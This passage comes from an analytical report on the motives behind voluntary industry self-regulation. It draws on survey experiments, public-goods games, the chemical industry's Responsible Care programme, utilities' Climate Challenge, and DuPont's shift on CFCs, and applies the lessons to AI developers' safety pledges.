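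Respondents chose policies in which companies alone decided on the measures only 32 percent of the time. They chose policies that left the decision to parliament 43 percent of the time, and those that involved companies, campaign groups and parliament together 65 percent of the time. So respondents objected to companies deciding alone rather than to companies having a role. Outside monitoring also raised support considerably. Policies without it were chosen 37 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent if the federal administration checked the companies' reports and 60 percent if campaign groups checked them too. Making the reports public added 13 percentage points.

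The researchers also varied what would happen if companies missed the target. The threat of binding rules by 2025, about five years after the survey, raised support by 18 points over a policy with no such threat. A deadline of 2045 raised it by only 5. On this evidence, a company that wants a voluntary scheme to satisfy the public would have to accept monitoring and an early deadline for binding rules if it misses the target. Those terms raise *c* and reduce the benefit of pre-empting regulation. A company that seeks them anyway is either more worried about the problem or more confident of meeting the target than one that offers only a promise.

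### Attitudes to AI rules

No published survey experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' pledges change trust in those companies or support for AI regulation. The closest is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), a study of who should write the rules. It surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposed regulations for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether they were national or international.

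Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preference for governments over technology firms was about a quarter as large and appeared in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.

A company-run scheme could satisfy much of the demand for regulation if people care much more about a rule's purpose than about who writes it, but they would first have to believe that the scheme was for their safety. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 US adults, 43 percent thought that rules proposed by AI companies were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 percent that they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 15 percent that they were meant to do both equally.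 The rest were unsure. Since only credible initiatives had a large effect in the Swiss referendum study, AI developers may find it hard to calm the public with a pledge alone.

American voters also express a much clearer preference when pollsters ask directly about voluntary and compulsory rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22. The institute is an advocacy group, and a question with only two options makes people look more decided than a choice among several features does. Neither poll measures how a new pledge from developers would affect these opinions. An experiment could do so fairly easily by showing one group the White House accord, a second group the same accord with outside audits added, and a third group nothing.

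Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who trusted technology firms were neither more nor less likely to support AI regulation, while people who saw AI as risky were more likely to support it. These are correlations, but they suggest that a developer could gain trust by making a pledge without reducing demand for regulation.

### Cooperation with and without punishment

Companies that join a framework can still free-ride. Economists study this problem in the laboratory with public-goods games, in which players choose between keeping money and contributing it to a shared project.

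*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) provides the standard comparison. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, and each began a round with 20 tokens. Every token a player contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so it produced 1.6 for the group but returned only 0.4 to the contributor. Each player would finish the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed. But a player who kept everything while the other three contributed everything would finish with 44, and the contributors with 24 each.

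In half of the rounds, players could see what each member had contributed and then pay to punish any of them. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by a tenth. A purely selfish player would never pay for this in the last round, and so, by working backwards, would not pay for it in any earlier round. In practice players punished often, and free-riders received most of the punishment. Average contributions, as a rough share of the 20 tokens, were:

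| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **New group every round** | 19% | 58% |
| **Same group throughout** | 38% | 85% |

Contributions without punishment fell over time, and towards the end most players gave little or nothing. With punishment in a stable group, contributions rose close to the maximum.

The students showed some goodwill despite the low figures. Some gave money they could have kept, and many paid to punish free-riders even when the groups were about to be reshuffled. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, help explain why contributions still decline. They asked 44 students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. About half would give more if the others gave more, and about 30 percent would give nothing in any case. When these people play together, the conditional contributors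 see others free-riding and give less.

A developer that is sincerely concerned about risk may behave like the conditional cooperators, keeping its safety commitments while its rivals keep theirs and relaxing them if a rival does not. It would then look much like a company that had never cared about risk, unless observers knew which company had relaxed its commitments first. Enforcement would help such a developer act on its concern by removing the fear that its restraint would benefit a less careful competitor.

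However, punishment by fellow players is not always reliable. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with students in 16 cities. In some places, participants also punished people who had contributed more than they had. Average contributions with punishment ranged from under 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to about 18 in Boston. An industry that leaves enforcement to its own members could have the same problem if most of them resent a company whose higher standards make them look bad.

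Unlike the students in these experiments, who gave away a few tokens and answered to nobody, chief executives answer to boards and investors, and the sums are many orders of magnitude larger. Companies also have lawyers, long memories and repeated dealings with one another, which might make cooperation easier than among strangers in a laboratory. The most important difference is probably that AI developers cannot see one another's safety work as clearly as Fehr and Gächter's students could see contributions. Those students knew exactly how much each member of the group had contributed before they decided whom to punish. A company cannot punish a rival for cutting tests if it never knew the rival had promised to run them.

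## Statistical studies of who joins voluntary programmes

Barnett and King measured how Responsible Care affected chemical companies' share prices. Responsible Care also provides some of the best evidence on who joins a voluntary programme and what they do afterwards. American chemical plants have reported their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987, so researchers can compare the pollution of members and non-members over many years.

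### The chemical industry's programme

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, almost five years after the Bhopal disaster. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that favourable public opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent. Industry polls also found that people did not tell chemical companies apart unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A company with clean plants could therefore do little on its own to improve its reputation.

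The association made the programme a condition of membership. Companies had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes of practice. The codes covered emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution, and how suppliers and customers handled products. They listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results, so a company could satisfy the pollution code either by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

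Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association's official policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none for this when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Many economists would expect a voluntary programme without formal penalties to fail in two ways. The first is adverse selection, in which companies with poor records have the most to gain from joining if outsiders cannot tell good members from bad ones. The second is moral hazard, in which a company can make less effort once it has joined, because membership protects it from criticism either way. Other scholars argue that embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new professional norms and shared know-how can still improve members' conduct.

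### Who joined

King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They added up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They based the weights on the EPA's thresholds for reporting accidental spills. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in that year. A facility that emitted more than this counted as dirty, and a company's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size.

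King and Lenox then used a statistical model to estimate how each characteristic changes the probability that a company is a member, holding the others constant. They measured how well known each company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. In 1990, members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than non-members. They also polluted more than similar companies and were more likely to operate in the more polluting branches of the industry.

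A company's branch of industry mattered more than its own record. The 1990 estimates imply that a company that was average in every respect had roughly a 3 percent chance of membership. The chance was about 5 percent if its plants were one standard deviation dirtier than their peers, and about 9 percent if it operated in branches that were one standard deviation dirtier.

These results fit two commercial motives. Large, famous and specialised companies have the most to gain from repairing the industry's bad reputation. Companies that pollute more face more lawsuits, inspections and campaigns, and membership gives them some protection because they can say after an accident that they followed accepted practice. But a company with dirty plants might also join to learn how to clean them up, or because its managers know better than anyone what the plants release. The model cannot show whether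 managers want to hide a problem or fix it.

It is also difficult to treat the members of 1990 as companies that chose Responsible Care, because most of them were in the association before the programme began. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, count 126 member companies in their sample in 1988, a year before the programme existed, and only 142 in 2001. They estimate that earlier membership of the association raised an average plant's probability of being in the programme from 7 percent to 40 percent. The association had lobbied for its members for decades, so a company could have accepted the codes mainly to keep that service.

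The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are therefore more informative, since they knew that the codes came with membership. King and Lenox found that they too were larger, more focused on chemicals and dirtier than companies that stayed out, but not significantly better known. Companies that left were also dirtier than those that had never belonged. So there was no sign that clean companies were leaving because of the dirty ones, as one might expect if adverse selection were getting worse. The programme had a disproportionate number of poor performers from the start, and this changed little.

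### Whether members improved

From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. The gap was modest, and over six years it would add up to about a third of the standard deviation between companies.

The gap was also sensitive to the method. King and Lenox repeated the analysis with fixed effects, which compare each company with itself over time and so remove any permanent differences between companies that the data do not record. The gap was then no longer statistically significant. But this method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

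A comparison with the years before the programme gave a firmer result. The yearly percentage cut in emissions was about 11 points larger in 1990–1996 than in 1987–1989 among non-members, but only about 2 points larger among members. This difference remained significant with fixed effects. Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period studied, so an industry association could truthfully have cited this progress even though its members had not led it. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it.

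On its face, this is evidence against concern for others as the usual motive for joining. Companies that joined because they worried about toxic emissions should have cut them at least as fast as companies that didn't join. But King and Lenox give some reasons for caution. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. They may also have produced more per worker, which would have the same effect because the study measured a plant's size by its number of employees. If members were cleaner than they looked in 1990, they may have improved slowly because they had already made the easy cuts. The models also explained only a small part of the variation in improvement, and the codes covered more than toxic emissions.

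### Pollution and accidents

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to deal with the main weakness of such comparisons, which is that companies choose whether to join. A simple comparison makes the programme look worse than it is if the companies that join are those that find pollution hardest to cut, and better than it is if they would have cut pollution anyway.

The solution was to look for something that affects whether a company joins but has no direct effect on the plant under study. Suppose local political pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it must do some of the work anyway, so Dow is more likely to join and bring all its plants into the programme, including one in Louisiana. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana. If many plants like the Louisiana one become cleaner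 when their owners join for such reasons, the programme probably caused the improvement.

In an early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, members' plants did not reduce their air pollution per employee relative to comparable plants. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. In the version published in a journal in 2013, which used more plants and revised methods, the estimate was a 15.9 percent increase in toxicity-weighted pollution. The estimate changed too much between versions to be very precise, but neither version supports the view that the programme reduced pollution.

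The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 percent. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that effect would save about $180 million a year.

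The smaller estimate is easier to believe. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the same research by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reports that in the raw data members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 at other plants. The larger estimate implies that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. Members did run more dangerous plants, but perhaps not dangerous enough to explain so large a gap. The larger estimate is also significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than most researchers use, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

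Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to financial incentives to explain why a programme would reduce accidents but not pollution. Accidents bring liability and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many of them by paying closer attention. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not limit several of the chemicals concerned, so companies gained little by releasing less of them. On this reading, members kept the promises that were profitable to keep. A company interested only in profit would behave this way, but a manager who cared about other people might also make preventing explosions the first priority.

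The accident study also found that companies were significantly more likely to belong to Responsible Care if their emissions consisted largely of certain hazardous air pollutants. American law required companies to install strict controls on these pollutants whether or not they were members. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation is that the law already obliged such companies to do much of what the pollution code required, so they could join at little extra cost and enjoy the publicity. In terms of the joining rule, these companies had a low *c* and could have joined without any concern for others.

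### Outside checks and the threat of expulsion

The association tightened the programme slowly. Nash recounts in *Industry Codes of Practice* that in 1994 the association offered members an optional review of their management systems by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The review checked whether a company had a plan for transport accidents, for example, but not whether the plan worked. In 1996 the association gave members until the end of 1999 to put all the codes into practice and began giving a board committee the names of lagging companies. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. By July 2000 about half the members had gone through the optional review.

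Part of the pressure for stronger checks came from customers. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need certification to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The chemical association argued that Responsible Care was at least as good. Ford doubted the association's way of checking its members and, in early negotiations, insisted on a third-party audit.

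In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King gives the research some of the credit, citing a federal government report which found that his work with Lenox had directly helped to improve the programme. After "some initial resistance", he says, the industry changed the programme's leadership, brought in third-party verification and designed a system for disciplining members. King is not a neutral judge of his own influence, and Ford's demands came before the study appeared in print. Still, the embarrassing evidence and the risk of losing a large customer probably reinforced each other, and both gave companies a commercial reason to accept audits.

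Outside certification became mandatory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared changes in accidents at 1,136 members' and non-members' facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant average effect. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a moderate improvement, but the result is a reason not to assume that an audit requirement makes a weak programme effective.

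Nash also compares Responsible Care with programmes run by the trade associations of chemical distributors, textile manufacturers, and forestry and paper companies. The distributors' association was the strictest. It suspended several companies that missed a self-assessment deadline in 1992, and in 1995 it expelled three that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside checker. It later expelled nine more for refusing on-site audits. A company that joins to hide its record has much less to gain from a programme like this, so the threat of expulsion should reduce adverse selection.

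The distributors had a business reason for being strict. Responsible Care obliged chemical manufacturers to audit the companies that distributed their products, and distributors were tired of undergoing a separate audit for each manufacturer. A single credible audit saved them trouble and helped them keep their suppliers. The textile programme also served business relationships. Only about a third of the association's members took part, and they tended to supply clothing brands, such as Levi's and the Gap, that had their own codes of conduct.

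Perhaps the most telling case in Nash's chapter is an industry that had no programme at all. A 1998 study estimated that side effects of medicines killed more than 100,000 Americans a year, yet the pharmaceutical industry had no plans for a code like the chemical industry's. Nash's explanation is that the public thought fairly well of drug companies, so their members felt no need for one. If concern about harm were what usually leads industries to regulate themselves, one would expect drug companies to have been among the first. (They also needed government approval before selling a drug, which may have made a voluntary code seem redundant.)

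### Early and late joiners

The date a company joins can be as informative as the fact that it joined. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) examines Climate Challenge, a programme that ran from 1995 to 2000 in which American electric utilities promised the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Each utility chose its own commitment and could leave at any time without penalty.

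The programme's declared purpose was to pre-empt regulation. The Clinton administration had been considering tradable emission permits, and the utilities' main trade association wanted to show that voluntary action made mandates unnecessary. Its president said that the industry would continue such programmes "while opposing government and international mandates". The Department of Energy also said that an effective voluntary effort might remove the need for legislation.

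Delmas and Montes-Sancho had data on 132 large utilities. They classed 62 as early joiners, because these had helped to negotiate the programme and signed at an official ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995. Another 21 joined between late 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 never joined. With other characteristics held constant, the two groups of joiners differed from the non-participants as follows:

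| Compared with non-participants | Early joiners | Late joiners |
|---|---|---|
| **Support for environmental laws among their states' members of Congress** | Higher | No clear difference |
| **Spending on regulatory proceedings** | Somewhat higher | No clear difference |
| **Membership of the trade association** | More common | No clear difference |
| **Position among the top four sellers in a state** | More common | No clear difference |
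| **Investment in air pollution controls** | Higher | Lower |
| **Carbon dioxide per unit of electricity, 1996–2000** | Lower | No clear difference |

Early joiners thus faced more political pressure and had already invested more in clean air. They also had a reason to record their earlier emissions cuts, since the Department of Energy had suggested that participants might receive credit for them if permits ever became compulsory. A utility that had not registered its cuts might later have had to cut again from a lower starting point, so some of the greenest companies joined for a reason that had little to do with the climate.

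Late joiners look more like the companies that adverse selection would predict. They had invested less in pollution controls than even the utilities that never joined, and afterwards they cut emissions no more than those utilities did. By then, staying out had become awkward. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit organisation put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had promised almost half of the cuts that the United States had pledged in 1992. After that, a utility could reasonably assume that nobody would notice if it joined and contributed nothing.

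When Delmas and Montes-Sancho combined early and late joiners, participants did not reduce their emissions significantly more than non-participants. They report a relative decrease of 14.1 percent for early joiners and 1.6 percent for all participants, but these seem to be yearly averages. In the example given for the larger figure, a utility goes from 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000, a drop of 70 percent. Hardly any utility could rebuild its power stations that fast, so the size of the effect isn't credible, though the evidence that early joiners did better is reasonable.

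The study improves on the test of pre-emption by Maxwell and colleagues, whose measure of regulatory threat could also have reflected residents' values. Delmas and Montes-Sancho included both the voting records of a state's members of Congress and its residents' membership of the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation. The voting records predicted early joining but Sierra Club membership did not, as one would expect if utilities were responding more to lawmakers than to residents' environmental values. This is still a correlation across states that differ in many other ways.

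### From characteristics to reasons

These studies include proxies for most terms in the joining rule. Political pressure is a proxy for the probability of regulation, a famous name for part of the market benefit *b*, and past investment for a lower cost *c*. None of the studies measures *h*, the value a company places on reducing harm to other people. If *h* influences who joins, its effect is in the variation the models don't explain, along with the effects of luck, habit, friendships between executives and errors in the data.

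Much remains unexplained. Delmas and Montes-Sancho's model classified 76 percent of its observations correctly, but about 60 percent of the observations were of participants, so guessing "participant" every time would have been right about 60 percent of the time. Concern about harm could have influenced some decisions, but we cannot tell from the model which ones.

Averages also hide differences between companies. Nash describes a study in which Howard and colleagues interviewed people at 16 mid-sized members of Responsible Care in 1995. At some companies the programme had changed little except the paperwork, and others used it mainly to advertise what they already did. A third group found it useful for improving their practices. A few companies put substantial resources into it, and people there spoke of a "whole new way of thinking". A regression could find no average improvement in a programme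 that included all of these companies. The interviewees may also have described their employers too favourably.

For frontier AI developers, researchers mostly cannot estimate even the correlations between company characteristics and joining. Only six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, far too few for a statistical model with a dozen characteristics, and no public register records the risks of their systems as the EPA's does for toxic chemicals. King and Lenox remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because the industry they studied was one of the most closely measured in a country with elaborate reporting rules.

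Internal records can give more direct evidence of managers' reasons. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite work by Givel, who used previously confidential documents from the chemical association to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort meant to stave off regulation. Such documents show what the association's staff and leading members wanted from the programme. They are weaker evidence about the other companies that signed, some of which may have sincerely believed in the codes.

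## Companies and the treaties on ozone, chemical weapons and biological weapons

Statistics on hundreds of companies can show which kinds tend to join a programme, but they rarely show why a particular company joined. DuPont's reasons can be studied more closely. It was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, and it resisted controls on them for about a decade. It began supporting international limits in 1986, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs altogether. Its managers publicly explained their position at each stage, so their explanations can be checked against the dates.

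### The pledge of 1975

CFCs are cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and by the 1970s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would break down ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

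*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reconstructs DuPont's strategy with help from company officials. (This Maxwell is not the economist behind the pre-emption model.) In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of US capacity to produce CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1975 its officials pledged to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". They also asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and a spokesman warned that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

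The pledge committed DuPont to almost nothing at the time, because the company itself would judge whether the research was credible and the threat significant. DuPont made it in a year when Congress was considering a ban on CFCs in spray cans and a dozen states had bills of their own. A company that only wanted to pre-empt regulation would have made the same pledge as one that honestly doubted the theory and meant to act if it proved right.

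If pre-emption was the aim, it failed. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would drop CFCs from its sprays. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk before the federal government had acted. The US then banned most CFC sprays in 1978. American producers were left with idle factories and could not raise their prices faster than inflation for more than a decade, while European producers kept selling to spray-can makers. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that US manufacturers lost about 20 percent of the global market. DuPont had learned that a national rule could hurt its business without hurting its foreign rivals.

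In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would destroy 16 percent of the ozone layer, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend controls to other uses. DuPont helped organise a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The pressure for regulation soon faded because the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, disliked new regulation, and the Academy cut its prediction to between 2 and 4 percent in reports published in 1982 and 1983.

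DuPont also gave up its research on substitutes. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) dates the end of such programmes to around 1981. Manufacturers then expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little prospect of a law that would force customers to switch. The timing fits the commercial account better than the scientific one, because the research stopped around the time the threat of regulation fell and before the Academy published its lower estimates.

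It is unclear how much work DuPont abandoned. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* puts its spending on substitutes at about $70 million in the second half of the 1970s, while another estimate is only $3 million to $4 million a year. The larger sum would mean that DuPont had invested seriously in being able to keep its pledge. In either case, it let the pledge stand while dropping the work that would have made it practical to stop making CFCs.

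### Support for a treaty

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted losses of that size or speed, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were responsible. Politicians and the public reacted to the "hole" well before scientists had explained it.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence alongside the company's production data. By then, growing use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the decline in sprays. Steed and McFarland found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. In their internal assessment, they recommended holding production at its current level, and senior management agreed.

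In a statement that September, DuPont said current emissions posed no immediate hazard. But all the models predicted significant ozone losses if emissions grew to between three and five times current levels, and scientists could not yet specify a safe rate of growth. DuPont therefore supported a United Nations agreement to limit emissions worldwide. It also said neither the market nor regulators had given companies the incentives they needed to bring substitutes to market. With those incentives, DuPont thought it could introduce substitutes in volume in about five years.

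That last passage comes close to asking for regulation, and Maxwell and Briscoe explain why a company interested only in profit might have wanted it. The two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and large customers demanded discounts. After-tax profit on the business was about 3 percent of sales in the early 1980s. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs. Making them would require complicated chemistry and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large companies could compete. But no customer would switch while the cheaper CFCs were on sale.

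Suppose a pound of CFC sells for $1 and yields 3 cents of profit, and a pound of substitute sells for $5 and yields 50 cents. Even if customers bought only a fifth as much of the substitute, the producer would make 10 cents for every 3 it made before. The 10 percent margin is invented, but the $5 price is at the low end of DuPont's projection. In the joining rule, *R*, the cost of regulation to the company, becomes negative if the regulation is international and slow enough for the substitutes to be ready. DuPont could then have supported a treaty even if it placed no value on the ozone layer.

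Regulation by the United States alone would have affected the industry differently. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. Steed was both one of the two scientists who reviewed the evidence and one of the people worried about regulation, so even one employee's motives are hard to separate.

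DuPont's preference for a treaty over a national law is also consistent with both motives. A treaty would bind its European competitors, but a company worried about the ozone layer would also want one, because production might otherwise move abroad. The pace DuPont favoured is more revealing. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted one of a decade or less. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, required production to fall by half by about the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont supported it after US officials gave assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from its terms.

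European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. Dugoua tested this with patents on 14 candidate chemicals. If companies had been hiding inventions, they should have rushed to patent them once the treaty was signed. Instead, patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. They eventually rose by about 400 percent relative to a group of industrial chemicals unconnected with ozone, though a second method put the rise at about 135 percent. DuPont probably had no finished product waiting in 1986. It was betting that its laboratories would do well once the treaty made companies compete to develop substitutes. That is still a commercial reason for wanting the treaty, but a less certain one.

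### Three weeks in March 1988

DuPont still opposed deeper cuts after the treaty. The sequence that changed its position was short:

- **22 February 1988:** Three US senators challenged DuPont to honour its pledge of the 1970s.
- **4 March:** DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, repeated the pledge but replied that the evidence did not justify "dramatic CFC emission reductions".
- **15 March:** The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere.
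- **24 March:** DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

DuPont's managers said that they had made the decision because of the science, and they had a good case. The panel estimated that northern ozone had fallen by between 1.7 and 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter, whereas earlier models had predicted losses only in the distant future. Aircraft measurements had also linked the Antarctic hole to chlorine. McFarland was the only industry member of the panel. As soon as the report was public, he and Steed told the head of the CFC division that production would have to end almost completely for the ozone layer to recover. Senior management accepted this within a week.

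A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision "one time that week". Later that year, Joseph Glas, who ran the company's CFC division, wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's position had always followed the best available science. *Making of the Ozone Hole* (Abbotts, 1990) repeats Glas's story of telling his family about the decision. His children said it was fantastic, and Glas told a newspaper that "it felt good".

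The decision also carried commercial risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that substitutes for refrigeration were at least five years away and that rivals in several countries were developing their own. DuPont had recently tested a promising replacement for a cleaning solvent and found it highly toxic to laboratory animals. If its main replacement refrigerant also proved toxic, the company would have told its customers to stop using one product before it had another to sell them.

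The dates partly support DuPont's account. The economics of CFCs barely changed between 4 and 24 March. Margins were still poor and substitutes still expensive, as they had been in 1986, so these facts cannot explain why DuPont reversed itself that month, but the panel's report can. Heckert's refusal is harder to interpret, because he sent it eleven days before the report came out, and one of DuPont's own scientists had worked on the report. The letter was misleading if DuPont's leaders already knew the findings, but if they didn't, the reversal looks more like an honest response to new information.

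But the report changed the politics and the science at the same time. Bills already before Congress would have required the United States to go beyond the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont officials expected the panel's findings to bring faster regulation. The vice-president for external affairs argued that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont did not, and wanted DuPont to go first and get most of the credit. These considerations would have led even a company unconcerned about ozone to act in the same week.

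The senators' letter may also have influenced DuPont. Company officials denied that it had any effect, but they did not visit Robert Stafford, who had started the challenge, when they explained the new policy to several other senators. Though vague, the promise DuPont had made 13 years earlier gave critics something to hold it to.

Falkner disputes that the science left DuPont no choice. The panel did not prove conclusively that CFCs had caused the northern ozone losses, and it prescribed no policy. DuPont could have argued, as most companies that used CFCs continued to do, that the treaty was a reasonable compromise. Falkner thinks the company saw where the evidence was heading and moved early to influence the timetable. Maxwell and Briscoe largely agree. They think DuPont made the real decision in 1986, when it turned towards substitutes, and that the 1988 announcement only sped up a change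 already under way.

By 1980 the National Academy had predicted an ozone loss of 16 percent, far more than the panel measured in 1988, and DuPont responded by organising a lobby. The earlier figure came from a model, though, and a cautious scientist would trust the later measurements more. In 1980 DuPont also had no treaty to create a market for substitutes and no way to stop European producers from taking its customers. The new evidence probably did trigger the decision of March 1988, but DuPont had been able to ignore alarming evidence when acting on it was expensive.

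### After the promise

The phase-out was also cheap for a company of DuPont's size. CFC sales of about $600 million a year made up 2 percent of its revenue. If the profit margin of the early 1980s still held, the CFC business earned around $18 million a year after tax. Falkner reports that DuPont committed more than $30 million to substitute research in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. These are sunk costs, but companies also make such investments when they expect to earn the money back.

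Heckert's letter to the senators called for "an orderly transition" but did not say when DuPont would end production, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* pointed out. DuPont later settled on 2000. Hoechst, a German producer that earned only about 0.5 percent of its turnover from CFCs, chose 1995 and stopped in 1994. When governments met in London in 1990 to strengthen the treaty, European negotiators wanted to end CFC use by 1997. DuPont doubted that this was possible, and the final agreement kept to 2000.

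DuPont sometimes pushed for a faster phase-out. In 1991, after new measurements from the Arctic, its executives urged the EPA to bring the American deadline forward. The company planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but the US government asked it to continue for another year because carmakers feared a shortage of coolant for the 140 million cars already on the road. The extra year was therefore not a broken promise by DuPont.

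DuPont's position on the substitutes is a better test, because the scientific and commercial accounts lead to different predictions. Some of the substitutes, known as HCFCs, also destroy ozone, though much less than CFCs do. DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand with them. A company guided mainly by the science might have been expected to accept early limits on HCFCs. DuPont instead defended its new product, as a company guided by profit would, and told Congress that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes and keep customers on CFCs for longer.

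This argument had some merit, since one HCFC did less than 2 percent as much damage as the CFC it was meant to replace. By 1991 DuPont had accepted regulation of the most harmful HCFCs. DuPont argued for a fast phase-out of the CFCs it was giving up, but in 1992 it and a French producer successfully lobbied for a long timetable for the HCFCs it was about to sell, with some use in the air conditioners of large buildings allowed until 2030.

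Falkner disagrees with Maxwell and Briscoe about whether producers profited from the change. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a marginal business that regulation could make lucrative. Falkner argues that producers never found a solution in which everyone gained. They lost a profitable niche and paid heavily to replace it, and then many customers left. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water or to skip cleaning, and spray-can makers switched to cheap hydrocarbons. Congress also taxed the windfall that producers might have made as CFCs became scarce. Much of this disagreement arises because Maxwell and Briscoe's evidence concerns what managers hoped for in 1986, while Falkner describes what happened afterward. The managers' hopes are what matter for judging their motive.

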